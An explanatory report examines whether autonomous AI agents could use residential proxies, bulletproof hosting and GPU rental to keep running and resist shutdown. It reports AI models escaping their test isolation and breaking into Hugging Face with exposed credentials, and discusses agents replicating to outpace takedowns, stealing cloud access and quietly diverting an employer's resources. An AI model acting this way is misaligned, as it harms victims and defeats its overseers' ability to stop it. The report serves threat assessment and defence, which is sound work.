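# Residential proxies, bulletproof hosting and rented compute as resources for autonomous AI agents

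## What an agent without an operator would need, and what is for sale

Residential proxy services sell internet access through other people's home connections. Bulletproof hosts rent out servers and ignore complaints about what their customers do with them. Compute rental firms rent out, usually by the hour, the specialised processors that large AI models run on. All three businesses developed to serve human customers, but AI risk researchers have become interested in autonomous agents as possible customers too. An autonomous agent is an AI model, connected to tools, that plans and acts over many steps without a person approving each one.

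Today's agents mostly depend on a person or company to pay for the model, open the accounts and provide the machines. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calls such an agent "sponsor-bound" and describes stopping it as trivial, since the sponsor can end the process or revoke its credentials. The worry is about an unmonitored agent, which neither its developer nor a responsible operator is watching or able to stop. If such an agent had harmful goals, or somebody had set it to harmful work, could it get what it needs from sellers who do few checks and ignore complaints, and would that keep it running once people tried to shut it down?

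### Where the idea comes from

The question took roughly its present form in December 2023, in a paper from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, coined the term "autonomous replication and adaptation". On their definition, an AI system is capable of it to the extent that it can do all of the following by itself:

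- make money, whether by freelance work or by cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its own weights and supporting software on new machines, and improve itself;
- notice when a strategy is failing and try a different one.

Model weights are the files of numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it. The definition does not require the system to steal its weights from its developer. Kinniment and colleagues left out that requirement because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful if the weights had already leaked or been stolen. The step from money to computing power ties the definition to markets, because it works only if somebody will sell that power.

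Researchers tested four simple agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, on twelve tasks meant to be easier than real autonomous replication. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, and the paper judged them "far from capable" of autonomous replication. Those models are long obsolete, but the test is still instructive because the researchers supplied resources that an agent without an operator would have had to find for itself. Agents of the time often failed to open accounts with web services such as email providers, so for most tasks the researchers gave them working credentials. The agent that had to install a small open model on a rented server received a cloud account. Another, in a simulated phishing exercise, started with an email account and a debit card.

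Later work divided the problem differently. Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test four abilities: obtaining resources, extracting model weights, replicating onto new computers and persisting there for long periods. They found in 2025 that the five leading models they tested posed no credible threat of self-replication, but succeeded on many components and were improving fast. AISI treats money and computing power as alternative resources, which is sensible because an agent that can get free or stolen processors needs less money.

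### Six needs

Qu and colleagues add up the running costs of a self-funding agent: inference (running a trained model to produce output), external tools, rented servers and storage, transaction fees, and waste from failed attempts. Together with the two lists of abilities, these costs give six things that an agent would need.

1. A model, which can be either access to one that a company runs or a copy of the weights.
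2. Processors to run it, if the agent holds the weights itself. For large models these are GPUs, the type of chip on which such models usually run. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) puts the rent for mid-size models at about $1 to $8 an hour.
3. Ordinary servers. A language model only produces output. A separate program has to turn that output into actions, and something has to store the agent's files, passwords and notes. None of this takes a GPU.
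4. Network access that other sites do not block.
5. Accounts with email providers, hosts, payment firms and marketplaces. Many of these run identity checks, known in the trade as KYC ("know your customer"), to verify who a customer is.
6. Money, and somewhere to keep it.

METR's definition, RepliBench's four abilities and Qu and colleagues' sum of costs do not list unblocked network access separately. That may be because those researchers were studying what an agent can do, and blocking depends on other people. The omission matters because many commercial websites block automated visits.

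Having money does not automatically get an agent the other five. Qu and colleagues rank agents on four levels. An agent at the second level covers its own costs but still runs on one particular host, or through an account tied to somebody's identity, so shutting down that one instance stops it however much money it has. Only at the third level can an agent survive the loss of a host, because it can set up copies of itself on new machines. At the fourth, it can also revise its own methods as conditions change. The markets matter most between the second and third levels, because the agent has to obtain those new machines somewhere.

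### Whose computers the model runs on

The first item on the list, the model, largely determines who can stop the agent. If a company serves the model over the internet, every step the agent takes requires a request to that company's computers. The company can refuse the requests or close the account, leaving the program with nothing to direct it until it gets another model.

A company can use this power only if it notices that there is something to stop. In July 2026 OpenAI's models, running in internal security tests, got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI held both the model and the machines, so it was able to stop the test runs and quarantine the weights, as *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) recounts. It also deactivated and encrypted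 the internal model involved, according to an earlier notice (OpenAI, 2026). But by OpenAI's timeline, the models first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on July 11, eight days before the security alert that set off OpenAI's investigation.

An agent that runs weights it holds itself has no such company behind it. The simplest source is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and whose publisher cannot recall existing copies. Leaked or stolen weights would also work. Anyone trying to stop such an agent has to target its machines, network access, accounts or money, and therefore has to deal with the suppliers of those things. If the suppliers cooperate, an agent with its own weights is not obviously harder to stop than any other unwanted program.

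A victim may not be able to tell which sort of agent it is facing. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published five days before OpenAI came forward, left open whether the intruder was using a hosted model with its safeguards defeated or an unrestricted open-weight one. The model mainly responsible turned out to be a research model that OpenAI had never released. Until OpenAI identified itself, Hugging Face had no way of knowing which company, if any, could shut the agent down.

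### What the three markets sell

Every request to a website comes from a numerical internet address, which sites use to decide whom to let in. A residential proxy is a paid relay that sends a customer's traffic through a household's internet connection, so the site sees the household's address instead of the customer's. The device in the home that passes the traffic on to the internet is called the exit node. Companies use these relays for market research and for collecting web pages in bulk, and criminals use them for fraud and to disguise attacks. *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, gives two reasons they are hard to defend against. Household addresses change regularly, so they don't keep a bad reputation for long, and blocking an address also blocks the family, who may be browsing from the same device minutes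 after a stranger's traffic has passed through it. Lumen's *Symbiotic parasites* reports nearly 20 million distinct addresses a day in malicious proxy botnets alone. A botnet is a group of devices that someone controls through malicious software without their owners' consent.

A residential proxy meets only the fourth of an agent's needs. The exit node relays traffic but does not run the agent's model or store its files. A residential IP address also does not help with a site that requires a passport.

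Bulletproof hosting is server rental by a provider that knowingly ignores or obstructs abuse complaints and legal requests. The British National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies*, a notice of November 2025, describes virtual or dedicated servers (a share of a machine, or a whole one) from firms that obscure who their customers are and often ignore police requests. That fits the third need closely, and it eases the fifth, since a host that hides its customers has little reason to examine them. The notice does not mention GPUs, so it is not evidence that these firms could host a large model as well as the program around it. It is also uncertain how much protection customers get. The agency's head of cybercrime said only that such hosting "can appear resistant" to police action, and the UK government, announcing the same sanctions, wrote of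 criminals who "think they can act with impunity". Hosts have a stronger motive to exaggerate this protection than officials have to play it down after imposing sanctions.

Residential proxies and bulletproof hosting complement each other. IST contrasts household addresses with business addresses, whose reputation is easier to score. A server in a data centre has the same drawback as a business address, so it may stay online while many websites block it. A residential proxy gives it an address that websites are more likely to accept. TrendAI's *The Rise of Residential Proxies as a Cybercrime Enabler* names both proxy providers and bulletproof hosts as key enablers of cybercrime.

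Compute rental is an ordinary, lawful business. Cloud companies and smaller marketplaces rent out GPUs, and commonly ordinary servers too, so this market can meet the second and third needs. Renting compute does not improve the agent's reputation with other websites. Suppliers also don't promise to protect customers from complaints, and a supplier that learns what its machines are doing can end the rental. Checks on new customers differ from firm to firm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) listed passing identity checks for cloud computing among the steps towards self-replication that models could not reliably complete at the time. However, Qu and colleagues point to a growing number of services that accept cryptocurrency, which anyone holding the secret key can control without a verified name.

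The agent would still need a model, accounts and money. Open-weight models are free to download, but none of the three markets, as defined here, sells an agent an identity or provides it with an income.

### Directed, runaway and released agents

How much of the list an agent must obtain for itself depends on how it came to be running. In the simplest case, a criminal directs it. The criminal sets the goal, pays the bills, handles identity checks and can rebuild after a takedown, in which police, courts or companies seize or disable a service's domains, servers or accounts. The markets serve this criminal much as they serve any other, so evidence about criminal customers applies almost unchanged to directed agents. It applies less well to agents that have no person to do these tasks. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* also distinguishes deliberate deployment by people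 from agents acting on their own initiative, and notes that the latter face additional barriers.

A runaway agent is one that an operator starts and then loses control of. It begins with whatever the operator gave it, and the operator usually wants the agent back. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an extreme form, "rogue replication", in which agents copy themselves, secure computing power and evade shutdown, so that a population of them keeps running after its task ends, without anyone's authorisation. No incident on record in the summer of 2026 went that far. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) places three incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 of its scale for loss of control, and stresses that nobody had specifically authorised what the models did. However, Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*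 (2026) notes that the companies had deliberately relaxed the safeguards for testing, and that the models were still trying to finish their assigned tests.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged in February that agents lacked the capacity for the sustained operation that loss of control would require, but the OpenAI incident weakens that reassurance. By July OpenAI's agents were keeping an intrusion going for days, though as many separate test runs that pooled their notes on machines OpenAI was paying for. They also acquired some infrastructure of their own. According to OpenAI, they used one outside account to relay traffic and another to store data, getting into both with credentials that others had left exposed on the internet rather than buying access. An agent that can steal access this way may need a rental market less than the question assumes.

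A released agent is one that somebody deliberately starts and leaves to run itself. Qu and colleagues call this "launch-and-detach" and suggest two motives, profit and open-ended experiment, with the early days of Bitcoin as a precedent for the second. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) describes a partial example, an agent called Terminal of Truths that received a cryptocurrency wallet containing a novelty token and promoted the token, raising its value to over $1 million. That agent had money, which is one of the six needs. Qu and colleagues consider most such agents fragile because they tend to depend on a single source of income, typically issuing novelty coins.

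The person who releases an agent can download the weights, open the accounts, fill the wallet and pay the first months' rent in advance. The difficulty comes when a host closes an account and nobody returns to open another. A released agent may, though, avoid some of the interruptions that an ordinary agent faces. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) observes that an operator can suspend a misbehaving agent or reverse a fraudulent payment on a conventional platform, whereas decentralised infrastructure has no such party and transactions are final. This removes one way a released agent could lose its money, but the agent still has to find a seller who will accept the money and provide a machine.

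## Three views of how much these markets would help

Writers on agents without operators disagree about how much these markets would matter. Some think the markets would be enough, because an agent could buy everything it needs and no single seller could shut it down by refusing to sell to it. Others think the markets would not meet its needs, because the things it needs most are scarce or closely watched and the sellers who don't vet their customers are unreliable. Still others think buying matters little, because a capable agent would steal computing power, misuse access it had been given, or rely on human partners. Few writers hold any of these views without qualification, and several give arguments for more than one.

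### The case that the markets would be enough

Qu and colleagues state this view most fully. The highest of their four levels is the "self-sovereign agent", a persistent AI system that keeps itself running by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans, decides and acts through digital interfaces without needing people to take part. The definition requires only that any single actor would find it hard in practice to shut the agent down, so several suppliers or governments acting together might still manage it.

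*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* uses a stronger term, "unstoppable autonomous agents", for agents that nobody can shut down. The term covers released agents, which somebody deploys specifically to persist, and runaway agents, which escape their sandbox (the restricted environment in which a developer runs them) and copy themselves. Such an agent need not value survival for its own sake, because agents with very different goals may all find it useful to gather resources and stay running. AI researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence.

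The argument that markets could sustain such an agent has four premises:

1. The agent can hold and spend money without a bank.
2. Enough sellers will take that money without finding out who is paying.
3. The agent can replace what it loses at least as fast as suppliers and governments take it away.
4. It earns enough to go on paying.

Governments can ordinarily intervene in payments through banks. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* explains that the US government requires financial institutions to identify their customers and uses that knowledge to stop payments to or from people it considers dangerous. A blockchain, the shared public ledger behind a cryptocurrency, has no equivalent institution. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which advocates blockchains as the basis for trade between machines, presents this as an advantage. It calls identity requirements "insurmountable"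 for an agent, which has no legal status and cannot obtain government papers. It proposes that agents create a cryptographic identity for themselves when they start up and begin trading at once.

Money of this kind is useful only if somebody sells computing power for it. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a work of speculative design about agents that outlive their owners, relies on "permissionless compute", which is processing that anyone, even a piece of software, can buy without an account or approval from a company or government. According to the paper, an agent can already buy its own inference. It cites a live experiment in which agents held their own wallets and social media accounts and covered their own costs, with no human able to stop them. Qu and colleagues, however, class the same experiment with systems that remain limited in how they earn and how well they adapt.

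*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) adds sealed hardware to the argument. Some processors contain a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. If an agent generates its keys inside one, nobody else can use them, not even the person who deployed it. Responsibility then spreads across the hardware maker, the compute network, the model provider and the holders of any tokens, "none of whom can stop it". Taken literally, that claim is too strong. Sealed hardware protects an agent's secrets and guards its code against tampering, but the owner of the machine it runs on can still switch the machine off. The claim that nobody can stop the agent therefore depends on the premise about replacement.

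Qu and colleagues say that a "lineage" of copies persists if the rate *s* at which it brings working copies online exceeds the rate *d* at which defenders take copies down. This favors the agent because it doesn't need loyal or even reliable hosts. In a standard birth-death model, each copy reproduces at rate *s* and goes offline at rate *d*, independently of the others. A lineage that starts with *n* copies then has a (*d*/*s*)ⁿ chance of eventually dying out. If the agent sets up copies twice as fast as it loses them, that chance is one in two when it starts with a single copy and about one in a thousand when it starts with ten.

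Each replacement costs money, so the last premise is that the agent can earn enough to cover its costs. In *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, Segerie (2024) asked whether an agent renting a GPU for a dollar an hour could continuously earn a dollar an hour. If it can, the number of copies might grow exponentially for a while, though Segerie expected it to level off.

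Qu and colleagues concede that costs may exceed earnings in the near term, and think this helps explain why no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. But they argue that it would be enough for an agent to make money at a few narrow tasks, or during some periods, and that the range of profitable tasks should widen as running costs fall.

Qu and colleagues argue that a developer who wants profit could have reason to build a self-funding agent instead of one under tighter control. Many of the risks to a deployed agent come from platforms, which suspend accounts, limit use and change their rules, so an agent that depends less on any one platform is a better investment. Qu and colleagues describe three financial arrangements. In the first, all copies share one wallet with the developer, who can halt them by withdrawing the funds. In the second, each copy keeps a private wallet and pays the developer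 a share of any surplus. In the third, each copy keeps everything. They expect the two arrangements that pay the developer to appear first. If so, a person could still cut off funds to some of the earliest self-funding agents, but only to those that share a wallet with their developer.

Legal deterrence works only if there is someone to deter. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* recounts that American guidance from 2013 put the duties of a money-transmitting business on those who exchange or administer virtual currency, not on ordinary users. The survey finds it unclear whom enforcement would reach if an agent pays others directly from its own wallet and no human directs the payments. Qu and colleagues accept that regulation and control by cloud providers would make such agents rarer, but write that centralised control "affects prevalence, not existence".

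That is a modest claim about how many agents survive, but the argument is alarming because of what a few survivors could do. Segerie argued that once a capable open-weight model could support itself and adapt, removing every copy would take too many resources, since a single surviving copy could spread again. Competition among the copies would then favour those best at preserving themselves, whatever goals they had started with. Segerie gave a 60% chance that a fully adaptive agent would set off an irreversible process and a gradual loss of human control. Segerie did not expect the first such agents to be deadly, and called for an international nonproliferation treaty.

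### The case that the markets would fail it

Sceptics replied to Segerie that an agent could survive without being dangerous. They argued that an agent of roughly human ability would live at the fringes of society and spend much of its effort evading the people trying to shut it down. To stay relevant, it would also have to improve as fast as the leading AI companies with a small fraction of their computing power. If it fell behind, it would face defences built with models that were further ahead of its own each year. A superintelligent agent, one far more capable than any human, might overcome these obstacles, but the sceptics were denying the threat from the much less capable agents that would come first.

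By 2026 the argument relied more on hardware. The strongest models run efficiently only on specialised processors, and the companies that build those models, together with their suppliers, control a growing share of them. An intruder can stay on a neglected office computer for months, but GPU clusters earn so much that their owners have good reason to notice a stranger using them, and can wipe and restart the machines. Large lawful customers also buy capacity in bulk and years ahead, so an agent renting by the hour would pay more for what was left.

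The agent could switch to a smaller model that runs on a good home graphics card. This would avoid the shortage of processors, but sceptics think the agent would lose most of what made it worrying. They expect defenders to use stronger models to find and repair the weaknesses that a small model could exploit, leaving the agent with computing power that nobody else wanted. Others reply that many organisations do not repair even well-known weaknesses, so a model far behind the best ones may still be good enough to use against a hospital with outdated software.

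The sceptics accept that an agent might well obtain money, because crime is hard to prevent. They think it is much easier to police the agent's spending on computing power, because it has to deal with a seller. A seller with large amounts of GPU capacity is regulated and could lose its premises and bank accounts. For anything bigger than casual rental, such sellers may also verify that the customer is a real company and check its credit.

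Cryptocurrency is only a limited way around this. The emerging systems for payments between agents rely overwhelmingly on stablecoins, tokens whose issuers tie their value to the dollar, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*. The two biggest issuers can freeze their tokens and do so when sanctions authorities ask. An agent could therefore lose the use of its money even if nobody can close its wallet. It could instead hold a cryptocurrency that has no issuer, but the prices of those swing widely, which makes them poorly suited to paying rent that is due every hour.

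Sellers who ask no questions may also cheat the agent. An agent without a legal identity cannot sue a host that takes its money and disappears, or report a theft to the police. If it hires people to buy and install processors, they can steal the hardware, inform on it, or threaten to shut it down unless it pays them more. Human criminals also deal with unreliable partners, but they can lie low for a year and live on other income, while an agent stops running if it stops paying for computation.

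The sceptical argument about earnings is that competition would keep an outlaw agent from making a living. If an autonomous agent could support itself by selling services, so could agents that companies own and supervise, and companies would run as many of these as were profitable. This would push the price of AI work down towards the cost of the computing power it uses. A lawful agent that buys computing cheaply could break even at that price. An outlaw agent would lose money on every job if it paid more for the same processors, paid intermediaries, and lost some of its prepaid rent whenever a host closed its account.

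An agent could escape this too by selling something that lawful agents will not. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent seeking steady revenue might discover that illicit work pays much better than honest work, even if nobody designed it for crime. In the sceptics' view, this only replaces one difficulty with another, since a criminal agent gives victims, banks and police a reason to look for it.

Some of Qu and colleagues' points also support this view, although they reject its conclusion. They wrote in April 2026 that there was still little evidence that agents could support themselves for long in realistic conditions. Agents often build on their own earlier output, so a small early mistake can spread through their later work. Agents that try to improve themselves can also break things that used to work. A company's engineers would notice and repair such damage, but an agent on its own might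 keep paying for copies of itself that no longer functioned.

The last premise is that people would hunt an agent they knew to be loose. The sceptics argue that growth would make such an agent easier to find, since it would leave more traces as it ran more copies and spent more money. An agent spending millions of dollars on computing would amount to a large criminal organisation, and the police have many ways of finding those. If governments became alarmed enough to agree to slow AI development as a whole, they could surely also agree to suppress stray agents.

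Their opponents doubt that the hunt would be so determined. They know of no law against an autonomous agent existing if it breaks no other laws, and shutting one down everywhere might need the help of dozens of countries. There could be little will to pursue an agent that did no visible harm. They also point out that insurgent groups and hacker networks have outlasted expensive efforts to eliminate them, and that an agent split into many separate cells might do the same. Some of them grant that governments could shut stray agents out of most of the world's GPU supply, and claim only that eliminating the last copies would be hard. The two sides are fairly close on that narrower point, because a sceptic can accept that a few copies would survive and still expect them to be only a nuisance.

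### The case that the markets are secondary

In the arguments so far, the agent is mostly a customer. A third view is that an agent capable of using these markets would have little reason to. If it can set up servers, manage money and evade pursuit for months, it probably has most of the skills of a competent hacker and so would not need to rent.

Stealing computing power has advantages over buying it. The agent does not have to earn money first, deals with fewer outsiders who might cheat or expose it, and leaves no trail of cryptocurrency payments, which investigators have become much better at following. Criminals already use stolen cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency and to run AI models at the victim's expense. By this reasoning, using stolen cloud credentials is at least as viable as buying computing power, and possibly more attractive. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face fits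 the pattern, since OpenAI's models got their outside accounts through exposed credentials and bought nothing. Research on AI-driven worms, which spread between computers under a language model's direction, also suggests that an agent could run on processing power it takes from others.

Stolen access is easier to lose than rented access. A paying customer may run heavy workloads for months without anyone objecting, but when a stolen account suddenly starts using many processors, the cloud company's monitoring may flag it and the owner will see the bill. Either can then revoke the credentials. An agent relying on stolen accounts would have to keep finding new ones, so it faces the same race as Qu and colleagues' self-funded lineage, with break-ins in place of purchases.

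Some agents would not need to break in. A company that employs an agent to run part of its business gives it machines, accounts and perhaps a budget. If the agent's goals differed from its employer's, it might quietly use some of those resources for its own purposes. It would already have a verified identity, a good payment record and a network address that nobody had reason to block. An agent that left would have to replace all of this through sellers of doubtful quality. Sceptics about stray agents add that companies are deploying millions of AI models on purpose, some of them in sensitive work such as AI research, and that a misaligned model in such a position could do more damage than a stray one.

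Human partners are the remaining substitute for these markets. A partner with a bank account and a passport can pass identity checks, sign a lease and carry a computer into a building. The partner might share the agent's aims or only want the money. For example, someone with a few GPUs, electricity and an internet connection could sell inference to stray agents and ask nothing about them. Qu and colleagues note that online platforms already let agents hire people for physical tasks, and worry about agents becoming employers, including for criminal work.

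Human help carries some risk for both sides. An operator who rebuilds an agent's servers after a shutdown gives investigators another chance to identify the operator. A cautious criminal or intelligence service might therefore prefer an agent that obtains its own machines and never contacts its operator. The same reasoning that ranks buying second thus also gives a reason to expect agents to buy more.

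These arguments assume that, to keep a hacking campaign going for months, an agent must set up its infrastructure, coordinate its copies, acquire computing power and money, avoid detection and shutdown, and adapt as its opponents do. It could buy some of what it needs, but a sensible agent would combine buying with other methods. For example, it might run its main model on stolen processors and rent a cheap server and a proxy so that those processors do not connect to its victims directly. Proponents of this view likewise recommend a combination of defences: slowing the spread of dangerous models, strengthening likely targets, getting better at recognising agents, and cutting off computing power and funds. Identity checks by compute sellers fall under the last of these, and nobody in this camp expects them to be sufficient.

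The argument is weakest for agents of modest ability. Most adults could learn to rent a server in an afternoon, but not to break into a well-run cloud account. If buying compute while passing as an honest customer is the easier task, markets would lower the minimum skill an agent needs to run without an operator, even if more capable agents later had little use for them. How much this matters depends on how many accounts an intruder with little skill could break into.

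### Seven points on which the views part

The disagreement comes down to seven questions of fact. The table gives what each view leads one to expect.

| Question | If the markets are enough | If the markets fail the agent | If the markets are secondary |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Network access** | Household addresses are cheap and plentiful, so losing one costs little. | Websites learn to recognise the traffic, or the proxy service itself goes down. | The agent mostly uses connections that come with stolen or borrowed access. |
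| **Hosting** | Many hosts tolerate bad customers, and a new one is quick to find. | Tolerant hosts are few, and they drop customers who attract serious attention. | The agent's program runs on a victim's, employer's or partner's machines. |
| **Processors** | Ordinary rental supplies enough GPUs, or small models become good enough. | Useful models need hardware that a few watchful companies control. | Stolen accounts supply GPUs, for short periods but repeatedly. |
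| **Accounts and payment** | A wallet replaces the bank, and enough sellers skip identity checks. | Sellers with real capacity do check, and token issuers freeze funds. | The agent uses an identity that somebody else has already established. |
| **Earnings** | Profit from a few narrow tasks covers the bills. | Competition from lawful agents pushes income below an outlaw's costs. | The agent needs little income because it does not pay its largest bill. |
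| **Durability of supply** | New sellers replace closed ones faster than authorities can act. | Closures hit many sellers at once, and the survivors cheat their customers. | Closing sellers barely affects the agent. |
| **Detection** | Each supplier sees only a fragment of the agent's activity. | Growth makes the agent conspicuous, and suppliers compare notes. | Victims and cloud companies notice it before any seller does. |

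The markets are enough only if an agent can buy everything essential at the same time. Thousands of household addresses are of no use to an agent that has lost its model. A dependable obstacle to getting any one essential resource, such as processors, would therefore stop an agent that only buys, but not one that also steals. Evidence that some market is closed to agents fits both the view that the markets fail them and the view that the markets are secondary. Choosing between those views requires separate evidence about how well theft works and how long stolen access lasts.

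Ten copies of an agent are much safer than one only if they go offline independently. If all ten sit with hosts that depend on the same network provider, one decision by that provider can remove them together, however quickly the agent normally makes replacements. Detection can also link their losses, because the copies run the same model and may share habits that give them away. An investigator who learns to recognise one may be able to find the rest. The view that the markets are enough therefore depends on suppliers being independent of one another as well as numerous.

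The answers may also depend on how large the agent has to be. A small model on a few rented machines might cover its costs, go unnoticed and survive the loss of several hosts. An agent would need far more processors and income to compete with AI companies or run thousands of copies of a strong model, and it would be much easier to notice. Much of the disagreement between Segerie and the sceptics is about whether agents could grow from the first scale to the second. Segerie expected competition among surviving copies to get them there eventually, while the sceptics expected the stray agents to fall further behind every year.

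## Residential proxies: where the addresses come from, what they cost and what they hide

Residential proxy companies openly sell the use of household IP addresses, at far lower prices than a few years ago. It is harder to establish how many independent suppliers exist and how many of an agent's difficulties a household address would remove.

### The path of one request

Suppose a program on a rented server has to load a page from an online shop without revealing the server's location. *Explaining residential proxy* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the program connects and logs in to the provider's gateway, a server that receives customers' traffic, rather than contacting a household device directly. The customer can ask for an address in a particular country, city or network. The gateway picks a household device that fits, sends the request through it and returns the page by the same route. Customers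 can have a new address for every request, which suits collecting pages in bulk, or keep one for a while, commonly between a minute and two hours, which suits tasks that involve logging in to a website.

The shop sees only the household's address. Someone who examined the household device could learn which site it was contacting and which of the provider's machines had passed on the request, but not who the customer was. The provider can also see the customer's account, the address they connected from and the sites they visited. Most websites now encrypt their pages, which hides the content from both the provider and the household but usually doesn't hide the site's name.

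*Resident Evil*, a 2019 paper by Mi, Feng and colleagues, was the first large study of residential proxy services. It examined five of them and found a second set of gateways, hidden from outsiders, between the gateways that customers used and the household devices. Security tools had flagged some of these hidden gateways as malicious, and the providers had dropped them. The gateways that customers used kept a clean record and stayed in service for a long time. Investigators who start from an infected device are therefore likely to find a part of the network that the provider can do without.

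### Why websites trust household addresses

Data-centre addresses come in published blocks, and few people browse the web from them. A site can therefore refuse those blocks without losing many real visitors, and Rijo reports that sites routinely refuse them.

Household addresses are also harder to blacklist because they change so often. Mi and colleagues found that 90% of them relayed traffic for no more than about 870 seconds, or roughly 15 minutes. Blacklists contained only 2.2% of the addresses in the study. When the researchers found an address before a blacklist did, the blacklist added it 22 days later on average. By then the address had probably stopped relaying, and an uninvolved household might have been using it.

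Those measurements date from 2017, and the advantage has probably shrunk since. Investigators for the Digital Citizens Alliance (2026), an American non-profit that campaigns on online safety, found signs of earlier fraud or crime on an average of 85% of the proxy connections they examined. Part of the gap between 2.2% and 85% must come from the difference in tests, because a score for likely fraud flags far more addresses than a list of known offenders. Even so, an agent that buys a household address today may well get one that strangers have already misused, and a shop that subscribes to fraud scores can subject that address to extra checks.

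### How homes join the pool

Some proxy companies pay app makers to include a software development kit (SDK), ready-made code that relays traffic through the user's device. The user normally sees a consent screen. In June 2026 the security firm Spur reported finding such code in 2,058 of the 6,038 LG and Samsung television apps it tested, according to Rijo. One of them, a Pac-Man game, let players choose between watching advertisements and allowing the television to carry strangers' traffic. The relaying continued after the player closed the game, and only deleting the app stopped it. Both manufacturers have since banned proxy code from their app stores, according to *How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* (Whittaker, 2026).

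Bandwidth-sharing apps pay the householder instead of the app maker. *Your IP, Their Traffic* (Corrons and Rubín, 2026), a study for the security company Gen, found that 17.2% of surveyed Americans said they used such an app. Only 8.8% correctly identified how residential proxies work. After an explanation, 76.5% said they would be concerned about outsiders sending traffic through their homes. Many people who agreed to share their connection evidently did not know what that involved.

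Other homes become part of a proxy network when somebody plugs in a cheap television box. Krebs on Security (2026) describes unofficial Android boxes, sold for $40 to $400 on large shopping sites, that commonly come with proxy software already installed. Synthient's *A Broken System Fueling Botnets* reports that several suspect models bought by its researchers were running a malicious proxy SDK on arrival. The Digital Citizens Alliance also bought boxes, which immediately connected to servers in China and accepted remote commands that could install or remove software.

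Some residential addresses come from botnets, whose operators hijack devices without paying for access or getting the owners' consent. The 911 S5 service, which the US Justice Department dismantled in 2024, was built using malware hidden in free VPN apps and included more than 19 million IP addresses. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that the operators of Aisuru, a botnet known for flooding websites with traffic, had updated their malware to make hijacked devices easier to rent to proxy companies. Renting out devices can provide steady income between attacks.

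Some "residential" addresses may not come from homes. Alarum Technologies (2026), whose subsidiary NetNut sells proxies, says part of its network consists of millions of addresses supported by hundreds of servers at partner internet providers. The FBI (2026) says small-business networks also carry residential proxy traffic.

Some proxy providers use both willing households and hijacked devices. Synthient caught the operators of Kimwolf, a botnet related to Aisuru, installing another company's bandwidth-sharing SDK on devices they had hijacked, and inferred that the company was paying them for each installation. A company that pays for installations may therefore receive hijacked devices from someone posing as an ordinary app publisher. Years earlier, Mi and colleagues had found that all five services they studied sent some traffic through programs that a security company classed as potentially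 unwanted, and that only one openly recruited volunteers. Among the devices they could identify, 43% were routers, cameras, printers and similar devices. A router may have been in front of a willing volunteer's computer, but few owners are likely to have volunteered a printer.

### Many brands, few pools

Proxyway's *Proxy Market Research 2026* (2026), an annual trade survey that relies partly on sellers' self-reported data, counted more than 250 active proxy sellers in 2025 and at least 56 new ones between then and March 2026. But household addresses are hard to gather in large numbers, and Proxyway estimates that the market supports only 10 to 15 companies with their own networks. Half of those networks overlap to some extent because they draw on the same sources. Most of the new residential sellers resell another company's network under their own brand.

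Comcast's *ResProxies What Hasn't Been Herd Yet*, based on a year's research by the American internet provider's security laboratory, describes a trade split between resellers and operators it calls wranglers. Each wrangler controls a "herd" of tens or hundreds of thousands of devices. Resellers run the websites, find the customers and buy or bid for access to one or more herds. A wrangler can sell the same address to several resellers at once. If a reseller closes, the wrangler can supply another, so all the addresses may stay on sale.

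Measurements from outside the industry support this. Mi and colleagues counted an address as shared only if they reached it through two services within the same hour, which rules out most cases where an address had passed to a new household. Two of the five services they studied shared infrastructure and a large portion of their addresses, and a third was reselling a fourth's network. In the Digital Citizens Alliance investigation, nearly half of 26 million household addresses appeared at more than one provider.

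In an extreme case, 28 proxy services could all reach the same few exits on the network of the Executive Office of the President, which serves the White House. Layer3 Intel's *Residential Proxies Detected on White House Network* (2026) recorded 236 observations of proxy traffic leaving that network through those services in 30 days, but on most days the company saw only one to three distinct exits. A buyer comparing the services would have had little sign of this overlap.

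An agent that spreads its purchases across ten brands is protected if individual brands refuse to sell to it, but much less so if a shared herd is lost. Brand names are also unreliable because they can change. Bitsight's *The Symbiosis of Residential Proxy Services and Malware Ecosystems* reports that a service Bitsight had linked to one malware family has since changed its name.

### How researchers count the addresses

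Mi and colleagues worked out the method that later studies follow. They bought access to the five services for $2,800 and, between June and November 2017, sent 62 million requests through them to web servers they controlled. Each request carried a unique label, so they could match it to the address that delivered it. They collected 6.18 million addresses in 238 countries and regions and, using a classifier trained on known examples, classed 95% of them as residential. They treated the total as an upper limit on the number of devices, because one device can appear under many addresses.

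Kimwolf shows how large that effect can be. Synthient put the botnet at about 2 million devices but saw around 12 million addresses a week, or about six per device. A longer count would inflate the number further, so two researchers could report very different sizes for the same network if one watched for a day and the other for a month.

Sellers' own figures are even harder to check. The largest provider in the 2017 study advertised 30 million addresses, but 16 million probes found only 4 million. If its gateway had picked at random from 30 million, those probes should have found about 12 million. Mi and colleagues could not explain the shortfall. The company may have been counting over a longer period, or its gateway may have kept returning to a smaller group of devices. Synthient has also seen several larger providers pad their pools with Kimwolf's devices.

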